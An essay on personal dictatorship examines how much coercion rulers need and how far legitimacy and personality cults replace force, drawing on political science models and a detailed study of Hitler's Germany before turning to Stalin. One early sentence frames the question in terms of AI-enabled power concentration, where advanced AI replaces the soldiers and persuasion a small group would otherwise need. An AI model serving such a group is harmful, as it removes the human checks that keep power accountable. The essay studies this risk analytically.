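# How Much Coercion a Personal Ruler Needs, and How Far Popular Support Can Replace It

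## What personal rule is, and whom a ruler has to coerce

Personal rule is government in which one leader controls appointments, policy and the security forces, and no party, army or court can effectively check him. It is one form of autocracy, a term that covers all governments that are not democracies. In other autocracies, a group of generals may share command, or a ruling party may replace its leaders on a schedule. Personalisation is the process by which a leader takes control away from allies and institutions. It is a matter of degree and changes over time, so a leader who starts as the first among a dozen colleagues may have only subordinates ten years later.

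Scholars have long disagreed about what keeps autocrats in power. Gerschewski (2013), in *The three pillars of stability*, sorts their work into three waves. Writers from the 1930s to the mid-1960s stressed ideology and terror. From the 1960s to the 1980s, scholars focused on economic conditions and informal rewards. Since 1999, most research has dealt with selective repression and how rulers tie other powerful people to themselves. The practical question behind this disagreement is how much force one person needs to rule a country, and how much of that force popular support can replace. The answer also matters for AI-enabled power concentration, in which a person or small group uses advanced AI to gain or keep power over a state or society without effective oversight. If software could do the work of soldiers or win over citizens, such a group would need less help from other people.

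### Force, belief and the leader cult

Coercion means using violence, imprisonment or the threat of them to make people obey. Gerschewski likewise includes threats, using a standard definition of repression as the "actual or threatened use of physical sanctions" to penalize and deter. Coercive capacity is the people, weapons and surveillance a ruler can use for coercion, whether or not he is using them. The agents of coercion are the soldiers, police, secret police and militias who carry it out, and who can also refuse, defect or stage a coup. Mass terror is killing or imprisonment on a large scale that reaches people who have never opposed the ruler. Most coercion falls well short of that. Gerschewski separates high-intensity acts, such as shooting at a demonstration or jailing an opposition leader, from low-intensity ones, such as surveillance, harassment or the loss of a job or a place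 in education.

Legitimation is a ruler's effort to get the people he rules to accept his right to rule. Legitimacy is their belief that he has that right, which the effort may fail to produce. Gerschewski counts mere toleration as success, as well as active consent. He also borrows a distinction from the political scientist David Easton. People give specific support in return for things the regime delivers, such as growth or safe streets. Diffuse support attaches to what the regime represents: an ideology, a religion, the nation under threat, or the leader himself. A recession should damage specific support faster than diffuse support.

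The idea of legitimacy as a belief comes from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *Economy and Society*, published after his death in 1920, he distinguished three grounds on which people accept another person's command. Traditional authority rests on custom, as with a hereditary king. Legal authority rests on rules and attaches to an office. Charismatic authority rests on devotion to a person whom followers credit with extraordinary gifts, such as a prophet or a war hero. For Weber, charisma depends on the followers' recognition, whatever the leader's real qualities. On this account, charisma can bring a ruler obedience that he does not have to enforce, but he has to keep proving himself with victories, miracles or prosperity, and followers may desert him if he goes too long without success. Because charisma is personal, it is also hard to pass to a successor unless custom or rules take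 its place, a change Weber called routinisation.

A personality cult is organised public veneration of a leader, whether or not the participants believe in it. It often appears alongside charisma but does not require it, since a state can print portraits and fill stadiums for a leader whom hardly anyone finds inspiring. Citizens who applaud without meaning it are practising what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, expressing support in public that they do not hold in private. Observers cannot easily tell this applause from the sincere kind.

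### The palace, the opposition and the street

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik reduces the politics of dictatorship to two conflicts. He calls the conflict between the ruler and the population the problem of control, and the conflict between the ruler and the allies who govern with him the problem of power-sharing. No independent authority can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies, and either side may turn to violence. An ally who suspects that the ruler means to discard him therefore has reason to strike first.

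Allies seem to threaten a ruler more often than the public does. Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by non-constitutional means between 1946 and 2008, and found that insiders had removed 205 of them, about two in three, in coups. Popular uprisings removed roughly one in ten. These figures count only the ways rulers fell, so they leave out populations that force or fear kept quiet, and a coup may itself be the generals' response to crowds in the street. Still, a ruler who won over the public but didn't watch his colleagues would be guarding against the rarer event. According to *Political repression in autocratic regimes*, the elite is also the most common challenger in formal models. Its members may hope to take the ruler's place, may prefer democracy once it benefits them more, or may offer it as a compromise to avoid a damaging revolution.

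Gerschewski divides the population in Svolik's scheme into organised opponents and ordinary citizens. The division is useful because these two groups and the ruler's rivals inside the regime require different amounts of force. The rivals are few, perhaps some dozens of ministers, generals and party bosses, but they have weapons or followings of their own and know the ruler's movements. Organised opponents, such as parties, unions, churches and guerrilla bands, may have thousands of active members, but arresting their leaders can cripple them. Ordinary citizens number in the millions. No ruler has enough police to compel each of them every day, so he depends on most people obeying from habit, belief, self-interest or fear of being the only one to resist.

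The amount of coercion needed also changes with time. To take power, a leader must defeat whoever holds the existing government's weapons or persuade them to stand aside. A few hundred soldiers may be enough if the rest of the army waits to see who wins, and a politician who wins an election needs none. Consolidation is often more violent, because rivals still have followers and opponents still have organisations. Once those are broken, keeping power may take fewer arrests, but the ruler must go on paying and supervising the people who would make them, because he cannot easily dismiss them and rehire them in an emergency. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) points out that rulers build repressive capacity slowly and may be locked in by earlier choices. Gerschewski's example of the building phase is North Korea, where the regime set up a countrywide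 network of prison camps and controls fairly quickly at the end of the 1950s. Each new police post then added more control than it would have on its own, because it joined an existing network.

### Legitimation, repression and co-optation

Gerschewski proposes a main instrument for each of these groups and calls the three instruments the pillars of autocratic stability. Legitimation keeps ordinary citizens compliant. Repression stops opponents from organising. Co-optation holds the elite together by giving people who could threaten the ruler office, money or privilege in return for loyalty. In practice the instruments overlap, since rulers also shoot generals and bribe opposition politicians. Burma's military regime mixed the methods by giving officers their own domains to profit from while collecting incriminating evidence against them in case it needed to discipline them.

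The pillars can support one another. A ruler who co-opts ambitious men deprives the opposition of possible leaders, and repression makes it more dangerous to become one. A popular ruler can co-opt officials with smaller rewards, because they ask for less when joining a side that looks likely to last. Gerschewski finds that legitimation and repression support each other least reliably. Popular support leaves the ruler fewer people to repress, but repression can destroy that support, which creates more people to repress and may start a downward spiral. Whether this happens seems to depend on the kind of support. A ruler who promises comfort and order damages his own claim to rule when his police fire on shoppers, but an ideology that names an enemy can justify harsh measures against that enemy.

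Gerschewski therefore expects stable regimes to fall into two patterns. In one, rulers mobilise the population around a struggle between friends and foes, repress heavily and bind the elite through a party. In the other, they keep people out of politics, deliver prosperity, repress more quietly and bind the elite through patronage. His later book, *The Two Logics of Autocratic Rule* (2023), tests this against forty-five East Asian regimes since 1945. He adds that no ruler can do everything, because money spent on the police is not available for pensions, and favours to one faction offend another.

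Control also deprives a ruler of information. Gerschewski found a 1967 memo in which an East German diplomat in North Korea described a polling booth with an unsharpened pencil. When an older woman asked what to do with her ballot paper, officials made her put it into the box as it was, so they learned nothing from her vote about what she thought.

### Why quiet streets prove little

Researchers usually start measuring how coercive a government is by counting deaths, arrests and reports of torture. These figures measure the coercion a ruler has used, but they can leave out the coercion he only threatens, because when everyone believes a threat, nobody defies it and there are no victims to count. Suppose a government jails every strike leader in its first two years and none in the next twenty. The lack of later arrests may mean that workers have come to like the government, or that they still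 fear being jailed.

Low violence can reflect either popular support or fear of the force a ruler holds in reserve, and the number of protests doesn't show which. Gerschewski considers treating protest as a sign that legitimacy is missing, but warns that people must be able to protest in the first place, so analysts have to allow for repression. Opinion polls are similarly unreliable where respondents fear the pollster. Better evidence of the force in reserve comes from the size and pay of the security forces, past massacres that people still remember, and above all moments when someone tests the ruler's threat to use it.

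The opposite error is to assume that subjects obey a ruler because he can coerce them. A government with a large police force may have survived mainly because harvests were good, and the force may never have deterred anyone. The force shows what the ruler could do, but we need further evidence that his subjects obeyed because of it.

### Trading loyalty for repression

Ronald Wintrobe, an economist at the University of Western Ontario, formally modelled the relation between force and support in *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (1990) and a later book, *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998). In his model, a ruler produces power from repression and loyalty, much as a factory produces goods from machines and labour. A ruler with more of one needs less of the other to hold the same power. Loyalty builds up slowly, so in a crisis the ruler can change only repression at once.

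An invented example shows the trade. Let power equal loyalty multiplied by repression, and let the ruler need 36 units of power to survive.

| Loyalty | Repression needed | Total cost if each unit of either costs 1 | Total cost if loyalty costs half as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 11 |
| 6 | 6 | 12 | 9 |
| 9 | 4 | 13 | 8.5 |
| 12 | 3 | 15 | 9 |
| 18 | 2 | 20 | 11 |

At the top of the table, two more units of loyalty replace three units of repression. At the bottom, it takes six more units of loyalty to replace one of repression. If loyalty and repression cost the same per unit, the ruler's cheapest choice is six units of each. If some new means of persuasion halves the price of loyalty, his cheapest choice becomes nine units of loyalty and four of repression. He may not be able to get that much loyalty if part of the population will never support him. If loyalty is capped at six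 units, he still needs six units of repression, however cheap persuasion becomes.

Multiplying loyalty by repression makes the strong assumption that a ruler who uses no repression has no power. If the example had added the two instead, enough loyalty could have replaced repression entirely. Choosing between these versions requires historical evidence. Wintrobe (2001), in *How to understand, and deal with dictatorship*, addresses the opposite case, arguing that repression alone is not enough and that successful dictators typically have the loyal support of some groups while they repress others. This complicates the table, because one group's loyalty does not necessarily reduce the force that a ruler needs against another.

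People can be loyal to a ruler they dislike. According to an account from Stanford's business school, the economist Gerard Padró i Miquel argues that members of a dictator's ethnic group may back him despite disliking him, because they fear a ruler from a rival group more. In Capéau's model, a dictator who lives off a single export crop buys the growers' loyalty with a higher price and pays for repression with what he keeps of the world price.

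How a ruler uses extra loyalty depends on what he wants. In Wintrobe's model, as The Independent Review (1999) summarises it, a dictator cares about some mixture of power and personal consumption. A "tinpot" wants only to stay in office cheaply and enjoy it, so when growth makes him more popular he relaxes repression. A "totalitarian" wants as much power over the population as he can get, so he uses the new loyalty to repress more. Islam and Winer (2004) concluded in *Tinpots, Totalitarians (and Democrats)* that researchers should not pool data on different kinds of dictatorship as if growth affected freedom in the same way in all of them.

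The model also implies that a tinpot should increase repression when the economy turns bad, to make up for the loyalty he has lost. *Purge to succeed*, a review of the book in Times Higher Education, cites the shah of Iran as a ruler who did the opposite and relaxed repression as conditions worsened. In the table's terms, loyalty to him fell from six to four, which called for raising repression from six to nine, but he cut it below six.

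### The dictator's dilemma

Wintrobe's best-known point is that a dictator does not know how much loyalty he has, though the discussion so far has assumed that he does. Wintrobe (1998) writes in *The Dictator's Dilemma* that a dictator cannot use force or money to find out whether people worship him sincerely or because he commands it. His example is the emperor Nero, who was proud of his lyre playing. Greek cities sent Nero every available prize, his dinner guests applauded him loudly, and he concluded that only the Greeks really listened to music. People tell a ruler less the more they fear him, so Wintrobe argues that a more powerful ruler has more reason to be afraid. A ruler in the table who believes he has nine units of loyalty will keep four units of repression. If only six of the nine are real, he has 24 units of power instead of the 36 he needs.

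Gehlbach and colleagues tested the logic of this argument with their own model and found it only partly right. Fear does hide discontent from the ruler, but it also hides it from his opponents, and a repressive state can mobilise its forces more easily. Suppose, for example, that the ruler and the opposition both initially think there is a 40 per cent chance that he is popular, and that the opposition will rise against a ruler who has not mobilised his forces if it thinks he is more than 40 per cent likely to be unpopular. Suppose also that a popular ruler always draws cheering crowds, while an unpopular one draws them only when people are afraid.

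In a mild regime, an unpopular ruler might draw cheering crowds one time in four. Cheering is then fairly good evidence of support. It raises the chance that he is popular to 73 per cent, and the opposition does not rise even if he leaves his troops in barracks. In a moderately harsh regime, an unpopular ruler draws crowds three times in four, so cheering leaves the chance that he is popular at 47 per cent, and the opposition will rise unless he mobilises. If mobilising would take away 60 per cent of what office is worth to him, he does better to bet that the crowd is sincere, though he loses that bet more often than not. In a very harsh regime, cheering is almost no evidence of popularity, but mobilising takes away little of the value of office, perhaps a tenth, so he always mobilises and the opposition never rises.

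From abroad, the mild and the harsh regime look alike in that neither has an uprising. The ruler in the middle faces the real dilemma, and Gehlbach and colleagues place Nicolae Ceauşescu of Romania in that position. In 1968 a crowd in Bucharest's Palace Square cheered him for denouncing the invasion of Czechoslovakia. In December 1989 he addressed another crowd there, was visibly shocked when it jeered, and was dead within four days.

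In a model by the same authors, a ruler who can manage information, for instance through elections that he partly controls, chooses less repression if he can build a repressive apparatus more or less freely. When building one is neither very easy nor very hard, he chooses more of it than he would without elections. The possibility that propaganda and police might grow together deserves as much attention as the hope that one will replace the other. This issue comes up again with the rulers whom Guriev and Treisman call informational autocrats, who survive mainly by convincing the public that they are competent.

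### The people who hold the weapons

This model's least realistic feature is that mobilisation always works. A ruler needs other people to drive the tanks and guard the prisons, and they may refuse. The Romanian army went over to the crowds the day after Ceauşescu's speech. Agents also want payment in proportion to the danger. Gehlbach and colleagues describe a "punisher's dilemma" from related work: the larger the threat to the ruler, the more he must pay his agents to meet it, until his own threats may stop being credible.

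Well-paid and well-armed agents are also a danger to the ruler, because a force strong enough to crush a rebellion is strong enough to remove him. *Dictatorships and the coercive dilemma* (2017), a blog post, quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay in which the historian Stephen Kotkin observes that professionals in repression can bring down their superiors and even the country's ruler. Rulers respond by dividing their forces and having them watch one another. They also practise security-force personalisation, which means filling the command of the army and police with people whose fate depends on the ruler, often relatives or members of his own ethnic or religious group.

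These precautions can weaken a ruler's protection against popular unrest. The political scientist Sheena Greitens calls this the coercive dilemma, in a book whose summary is reproduced in *Dictatorships and the coercive dilemma*. Preventing a coup requires security services that are fragmented and socially exclusive, so that no commander can act alone, whereas controlling popular unrest requires unified services that recruit from the whole society and can learn what is going on in it. A ruler therefore has to choose which threat to put first. He may then depend most on the loyalty of several thousand armed men. A leader cult that inspires the public but not the officers protects him less than its scale suggests, unless the officers believe that the public would fight for him.

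Four questions follow about any personal ruler. Whom did the ruler have to coerce: rivals in the palace, organised opponents, or the population at large? How many agents did the coercing, including those who only stood ready? What did the cult or the propaganda achieve that would otherwise have required force or money? And what happened when a shock came, such as a lost war, an economic collapse or a crowd that stopped cheering?

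## Germany under Hitler, 1933 to 1939

Germany in the 1930s is the strongest historical evidence that a leader cult can win real devotion. In *The Hitler Myth*, the historian Ian Kershaw (1985) judged that Adolf Hitler was remarkably popular with the great majority of Germans for almost a decade after 1933. Götz Aly goes further, writing that the regime was "not a dictatorship maintained by force", and other historians call it a dictatorship by consent. Whether they are right depends on the years examined and on which institutions count as coercive.

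### From chancellor to sole ruler

President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, and nobody forced him to. Hitler led the largest party in the Reichstag, the German parliament. In the last free election, in November 1932, his National Socialists (Nazis) had won 11.7 million votes, against 13.1 million for the Social Democrats and Communists together. The conservatives around the vice-chancellor, Franz von Papen, agreed to the appointment because they held most of the cabinet posts and Hitler had only two other Nazis in the cabinet. They planned to use his mass following to support an authoritarian government of their own. Evans (2007) argues in *Coercion and Consent in Nazi Germany* that the Nazi seizure of power only began with Hitler's appointment.

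Fire gutted the Reichstag on the night of 27 February. The next day the government issued the Reichstag Fire Decree, an emergency measure that suspended freedom of the press, speech, assembly and association. It also let the police open letters, tap telephones and hold people indefinitely without a court order. The police used it first against the Communists, who had won a hundred seats in November. Many other Germans approved, because fear of communism was strong in the middle classes and the countryside. Kershaw finds that the attack on the left made Hitler much more popular that spring. Even so, the Nazis won less than half the vote on 5 March, and reached 52 per cent only with their Nationalist allies. Ten days later Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, said that the government would not be satisfied for long with "terrorising the other 48 per cent" and would have to win them over.

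The SA, the party's brown-shirted stormtroopers, did much of the terrorising. In Prussia, Hermann Göring had enrolled them as auxiliary police. In Braunschweig they burst into a council meeting on 13 March and made the Social Democratic mayor resign. Men of the SS, the party's elite guard, then beat him unconscious and paraded him through the streets to prison. By the end of May the Nazis had forced seventy mayors and five hundred municipal administrators out of office across the country. They seized the trade unions' offices on 2 May. When the government banned the Social Democratic Party in June, they arrested three thousand of its leading members. In the Berlin suburb of Köpenick, stormtroopers tortured five hundred Social Democrats so badly that ninety-one died. State prosecutors brought many thousands of cases against stormtroopers that year, and Hitler ordered them all dropped.

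Evans estimates that the authorities detained perhaps 100,000 Germans without trial in 1933, and that 600 or more died in custody. Most of the prisoners belonged to the two workers' parties. There was about one arrest for every 130 people who had voted for those parties in November 1932.

The Enabling Act of 23 March let Hitler's cabinet make laws, including laws that broke the constitution, without parliament or the president. It needed a two-thirds majority. Göring, who presided over the Reichstag, illegally left the absent Communist deputies out of the total, although the act would have passed anyway. Only the Social Democrats voted against it. The Catholic Centre Party voted in favour, partly because it hoped the government would sign a treaty with the Vatican to protect Catholic institutions. It also had reason to be afraid, since stormtroopers had beaten up one of its former ministers,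 Adam Stegerwald, at a campaign meeting. The small liberal State Party also voted in favour. Hitler had told the deputies that they were deciding between peace and war.

Hitler also used the threat of stormtrooper violence against his own coalition partners, the Nationalists. They had welcomed the suppression of the left and did not expect to be suppressed themselves. When their leaders complained to Hitler on 30 May 1933 about attacks on their members, he threatened them with a three-day bloodbath unless they dissolved their party, which they did within weeks. The Nazis used violence massively against workers' organisations but selectively against Catholics, liberals and conservatives, for whom a few beatings and the threat of losing a civil-service job were usually enough.

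By early 1934 the SA had nearly three million members, and its leader, Ernst Röhm, wanted it to replace the army. Papen hoped to regain power when the ailing Hindenburg died. Hitler moved against both men on 30 June 1934 and in the days after. The SS shot Röhm and other SA leaders, and also killed Papen's secretary, his speechwriter and a former chancellor, General Kurt von Schleicher. Papen was put under house arrest. The army consented because the purge removed its rival, and much of the public seems to have approved too. Kershaw reports that the killings were popular, as even opponents of the regime admitted, because people disliked the SA and believed that Hitler was cleaning up corruption and disorder in his own party.

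Hindenburg died on 2 August 1934. Hitler added the powers of the presidency to his own, and the soldiers swore an oath of obedience to him by name. Evans's lecture notes, *The Nature of the Third Reich*, date the end of cabinet meetings to the same summer. Only the generals still had enough weapons to remove Hitler. He did not have to coerce them into the oath, because he was rebuilding their army and had just ordered the killing of Ernst Röhm, the SA leader who wanted to take it over.

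Later that month Hitler asked the voters to approve his new position, and officially about nine in ten did. In the plebiscite of April 1938 on union with Austria, the official figure was 99 per cent. Gellately, a leading historian of the Gestapo (the secret political police), has called such results remarkable evidence of popular backing. Evans describes how officials obtained them. Stormtroopers marched voters to polling stations that had no booths, or where signs on the booths said that only traitors entered. Police arrested known critics before the vote and released them afterwards. In some districts officials replaced so many "no" votes that the "yes" votes exceeded the number of electors. Evans thinks that Hitler might have lost a free vote in 1934, but does not doubt that union with Austria could have won a majority. The published percentages can't settle either point, but the regime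 may have had reason enough to publish them because they made doubters seem practically alone.

### The Hitler myth

The cult around Hitler began inside the Nazi Party in the early 1920s as a way of holding its factions together, and from 1926 members had to greet one another with "Heil Hitler". After 1933 the state extended the cult to the nation. Kershaw calls the resulting heroic public image the "Hitler myth". He argues that propagandists created it and that many Germans were ready to accept it because they already despised the failed parliamentary system, hated Marxism and believed that the peace settlement after the First World War had wronged their country.

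No honest opinion polls exist for the period, so Kershaw's *The Hitler Myth* relies largely on reports by government officials, party agencies and the regime's political opponents. In an interview with the British Academy Review (2015), Kershaw said that he came to prefer the term "popular opinion" to "public opinion" for his subject. Both official and opposition reports are slanted, because district officials had reason to tell their superiors that people were content, while underground Social Democrats had reason to hear discontent everywhere. Where the two agree, as they do on the purge of 1934, the finding is fairly strong. But the reports give no percentages, and their writers could only record what people dared to say in front of them.

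According to Kershaw, the myth worked by separating Hitler from his party. Germans found the local party bosses they saw every day corrupt, arrogant and petty, but they saw Hitler as a selfless statesman who did not know what these "little Hitlers" were doing. When Nazi officials tried to take crucifixes out of Catholic schoolrooms in 1936, churchgoers looked to him for protection. He stepped in only late, to end the quarrel, and his standing with them hardly suffered while the party's slumped. He also kept his distance in public from the pogrom of November 1938, which many Germans disliked for its violence, though they largely accepted legal measures that drove Jews out of public life.

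Germans credited successes to Hitler personally. Unemployment fell and the economy recovered. He sent troops into the Rhineland and annexed Austria and the German-speaking Sudetenland without a war, which pleased a nation that feared another one, and many people took him for a man of peace. This division of credit and blame helped him because discontent that might have turned into opposition to the regime became grumbling about the local party office.

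Hitler's popularity was real, but it had limits that matter for any claim that it replaced force. Industrial workers, whose living standards stayed at Depression levels from 1933 to 1936, were the least impressed by the economic recovery. People with roots in the Socialist and Communist parties resisted the Hitler cult throughout, and Catholics resisted its extremes. Kershaw also points out that the cult spread so quickly after 1933 because the Nazis had almost a monopoly of propaganda and had jailed or frightened into silence the people who would have contradicted it.

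The cult also affected officials. In February 1934 Werner Willikens, state secretary in the Prussian agriculture ministry, told agriculture officials from all over Germany that Hitler could hardly order from above everything he meant to bring about. The London Review of Books' *Hopping in His Matchbox* quotes Willikens's conclusion that each of them had a duty to try to "work towards him". *'Working Towards the Führer.' Reflections on the Nature of the Hitler Dictatorship* (Kershaw, 1993) takes its title from the phrase. Officials guessed what Hitler wanted and competed to supply it. According to a University of Oregon summary of Kershaw's argument, this competition also produced administrative disorder and pushed policy steadily towards Hitler's obsessions.

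Ambitious civil servants tried to outdo one another on Hitler's behalf, which saved him a great deal of supervision. It is harder to say how much of their effort came from belief, because those who correctly guessed what he wanted could expect promotion, and co-optation would produce the same behaviour. Hitler got this service without having to replace the existing state. Evans notes that in 1933 the Nazis dismissed or transferred only about 300 of some 45,000 judges, prosecutors and officials in Prussia for political reasons. The rest enforced the new laws with few objections.

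### Consent, or fear of the block warden

Robert Gellately's *Backing Hitler* (2001) makes the best-known case that the regime rested on consent. He argues that the Nazis aimed terror at small groups of outsiders, and that most Germans knew about the concentration camps and approved of them as a way of restoring order. He describes a society that policed itself, in which citizens helped the police by denouncing one another. Understanding Society's *Striving for consensus in Nazi Germany?* (2021) summarises a similar argument by the historian Nathan Stoltzfus, who portrays Hitler as a calculating politician, keen to have a contented public at home and relying more on incentives than on intimidation. The retreat over the crucifixes fits that picture well. The historian Helen Roche observes that Gellately and others who stress consensus have drawn substantially on Kershaw.

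The American historian Eric Johnson and the German sociologist Karl-Heinz Reuband surveyed elderly Germans in the 1990s and published the results in *What We Knew* (2005). A majority said they had been positive or mainly positive about Nazism at some time, and only a small minority said they had ever feared arrest by the Gestapo. Johnson and Reuband concluded that the regime rarely needed terror to enforce loyalty. Johnson later combined several kinds of evidence on the question in *Criminal Justice, Coercion and Consent in Totalitarian Society* (2011), which is sensible because each kind has serious weaknesses on its own.

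Aly argues from the small size of the Gestapo and the camps that Germany was a lightly coerced country. In 1937 the Gestapo had just over 7,000 employees for a population of more than 60 million, or about one for every 9,000 people. In 1936 the camps held 4,761 prisoners, some of them alcoholics and career criminals. These figures would support Aly's conclusion if they covered the whole apparatus of coercion, but they do not.

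Evans replies that the camp figures measure only a small part of the coercion. The camps emptied after 1933 largely because the ordinary courts and prisons took over the work. New laws made planning to change the constitution a capital crime, and printing a leaflet could count as planning. Spreading rumours about the government or joking about Hitler could bring a prison sentence. In 1937 the courts handed down 5,255 convictions for high treason.

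| Year | Concentration camps | Political offenders in state prisons |
|---|---|---|
| 1933 | Perhaps 100,000 people in "protective custody" at some point in the year | No comparable figure |
| 1935 | Fewer than 4,000 | 23,000 |
| 1939 | About 21,000 when war began in September | Fewer than 11,500 at the start of the year |

The last camp figure is the one historians usually give, and all the other figures come from Evans or follow from his numbers. Counting only camp inmates in 1935 would miss about six in every seven political prisoners. From about 1937 the camps held mainly the social outsiders whom Gellately describes, and the rise in camp numbers by 1939 did not reflect a revival of political resistance, which the regime had crushed by then. But in 1933 the camps had held mainly Communists, along with many Social Democrats, whose parties together had more voters than the Nazis.

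Prison was only the most severe of many penalties. In Northeim, a small town in northern Germany, the Nazis sacked forty-five council employees, most of them Social Democrats, from places such as the gas works, the swimming pool and the brewery, when other jobs were scarce. Landlords came under pressure to evict Social Democrats. Elsewhere, officials threatened Catholic parents with the loss of child support if they voted to keep church schools. Pupils who stayed out of the Hitler Youth risked leaving school without a certificate, and employers could have a troublesome worker sent to dig fortifications in twelve-hour shifts. Neither arrest counts nor surveys that ask people whether they feared the Gestapo capture these penalties.

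Another problem with the survey is that its respondents were born between 1910 and 1928, so many were schoolchildren under Hitler. In Berlin 62 per cent of those born between 1923 and 1928 recalled a positive or mainly positive view of Nazism, compared with 35 per cent of those born between 1911 and 1916. In Cologne the figures were 45 and 21 per cent. Older adults, whom the survey could no longer reach, had probably been less favourable still. Asked whether they had believed in National Socialism, admired Hitler and shared Nazi ideals, only 49 per cent of respondents gave a clear yes to at least two of the three questions. Most also recalled watching what they said to strangers and to known Nazis. Shame may have made people in the 1990s understate their old enthusiasm, but this caution is hard to square with a society that had little to fear.

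Denunciation is weaker evidence of enthusiasm than it first appears. The small state of Lippe, with 176,000 inhabitants, had between three and fifty-one denunciations a year, or at most one for every 3,450 people. In Düsseldorf the public prompted about 26 per cent of Gestapo investigations, and officers, informers, party bodies and other authorities started the rest. Many denouncers wanted to settle private scores, as Gellately himself acknowledges. Their motives matter a great deal for judging whether Germans backed Hitler, but much less for judging how many policemen he needed, since a spiteful neighbour's letter saved the Gestapo as much work as a loyal one's. In 1933 three-quarters of the "malicious gossip" cases before the Augsburg court came from denunciations in pubs. At the outbreak of war only a tenth did, as drinkers had learned to be careful about what they said.

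The dispute is partly about guilt, because historians who stress consent often worry that talk of terror excuses ordinary Germans. Evans answers that people can be responsible for what they do under pressure. He also cites the historian Dick Geary's point that consent means little unless people can choose between real alternatives. Geary is right about what consent means, but his point leaves open what Germans would have chosen. Evans proves that penalties reached into almost every household, but not that each household obeyed because of them. A shopkeeper who had voted Nazi in 1932, for example, may never have thought about the penalties.

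The evidence that the regime relied on force is clearest for the working class. Trade unions, strikes and the two workers' parties reappeared almost at once when the regime collapsed in 1945. The Allied occupation inflates the contrast a little, because it made it safe to be a socialist again and awkward to be a Nazi, but organisations do not return that quickly if their members have changed their minds. For millions of workers, force had suppressed a loyalty to the labour movement that the Hitler cult failed to replace. The case for consent is much stronger among the middle classes, who had less to give up and gained more from the economic recovery.

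### What radio and schooling changed

*Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) tries to separate the effect of propaganda from other influences by comparing areas where transmitters and terrain made radio reception better or worse. Before 1933 the democratic Weimar government controlled political news on the radio, and Nazi support grew more slowly where people could hear it. After Hitler became chancellor the broadcasts became pro-Nazi, and during the campaign for the March 1933 election Nazi support grew faster where people could hear them.

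Under the dictatorship, radio helped the party recruit members and encouraged people to denounce Jews, but its effect depended on what listeners already believed. Broadcasts increased hostile acts against Jews where antisemitism had long been strong and reduced them where it had been weak. Past antisemitism was measured partly by medieval pogroms and votes for antisemitic parties before the First World War. Kershaw, using quite different evidence, also found that the Hitler cult did best among people who shared its assumptions.

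Schooling seems to have had a deeper effect. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth (2015), in *Nazi Indoctrination and Anti-Semitic Beliefs in Germany*, used surveys from 1996 and 2006 to compare generations. Among Germans who grew up under the Nazis, the share of committed antisemites was still two to three times as high as in the population as a whole. The effect was again largest in districts that had supported antisemitic parties before 1914. The study measures antisemitism rather than obedience to Hitler, so it does not show how much policing indoctrination replaced. It does suggest that indoctrination worked too slowly to replace coercion at the start, since children take years to grow up and Hitler needed to break the unions in weeks.

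### The four questions in the German case

Hitler had to coerce organised opponents first and most harshly, and he did most of this in about six months. In 1934 he had rivals inside the regime killed over a few days. To control ordinary citizens, he relied on lesser penalties and on publicly punishing some people to deter others. Most Germans outside the persecuted groups could stay safe by conforming, an option Jews did not have. Conforming did not reliably protect Soviet citizens under Stalin, whose terror reached many loyal supporters.

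The regime had far more agents than the Gestapo employed. By 1935 the party had around 200,000 block wardens, minor officials who each watched a group of houses or flats, checked that people hung out flags on Hitler's birthday and could stop a family's welfare benefits. Evans puts their number at two million by the outbreak of war, including deputies and assistants. That was one for every forty people in a population of 80 million. Adding the SA, the courts, the police and the officials of the Labour Front and the Hitler Youth, he reckons that several million Germans took some part in coercion. Most did it part-time, and many no doubt believed in it. Popular support supplied the regime with watchers and enforcers cheaply, but did not remove the need for them. Fear also helped to keep them in line. In Augsburg in the mid-1930s, 22 per cent of the people tried for malicious gossip belonged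 to the Nazi Party.

The cult's main effect was to give the Nazi leadership more political freedom. Kershaw argues that Hitler's popularity freed the leadership from dependence on the conservative elites who had let him into office, and that repeated public acclamation discouraged opponents. A general who thought of removing him had to consider how millions of admirers would react. The cult also constrained Hitler, who knew that his standing depended on fresh successes. He came to believe in his own infallibility, so fewer and fewer people could tell him when he was wrong.

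No serious failure tested Hitler's popularity in peacetime. The test came during the war, above all with the defeat at Stalingrad in early 1943, for which many Germans held him personally responsible. His popularity fell steeply, as Weber's account of charisma would predict, yet the regime survived for more than two years. When officers tried to kill him in July 1944, loyalty to him briefly revived. In March 1945, at a war memorial in the Bavarian town of Markt Schellenberg, an army commander called for a "Sieg Heil" for the Führer, and the soldiers, militia and townspeople all stayed silent. Terror inside Germany had grown as belief in Hitler declined. According to Evans, fear was greatest in the war's last eighteen months, when police and courts ruthlessly suppressed even talk about the extermination of the Jews.

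## The Soviet Union under Stalin and China under Mao

Joseph Stalin in the 1930s and Mao Zedong in the 1960s presided over mass killing while their personality cults were at or near their height, so the terror can't simply have been a substitute for lost popularity, as it may have been in Germany late in the war. Both men already dominated their parties when the terror began. Whether they needed it to rule alone, or chose it because they already ruled alone, depends on which victims one considers. Stalin plausibly made himself safer by destroying the party and army elite. But that does not explain why his police shot hundreds of thousands of peasants, labourers and members of ethnic minorities, or why most of China's victims died after Mao had beaten his opponents.

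### Stalin's rise and the start of his cult

Stalin became general secretary of the Communist Party in 1922, which gave him great influence over appointments. After Lenin's death in 1924, he was one of several possible successors. He defeated the others in turn by assembling majorities in the party's leading bodies, while the secret police arrested or exiled some of their followers. Leon Trotsky was out of the country by February 1929, and Nikolai Bukharin lost his seat on the Politburo, the party's top committee, that November. Stalin defeated both men without killing them, though he had them killed later.

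Pravda, the party newspaper, filled much of its issue of 21 December 1929 with tributes for Stalin's official fiftieth birthday, and historians usually date his cult from then. The praise died down for some years and returned on a larger scale from 1933. At the party congress of early 1934, several defeated rivals, including Bukharin, praised him in their speeches. Stalin had already beaten these men when the cult began, so the cult cannot have caused his victory. Its first audience was party officials, who could see from it that they now had to please Stalin.

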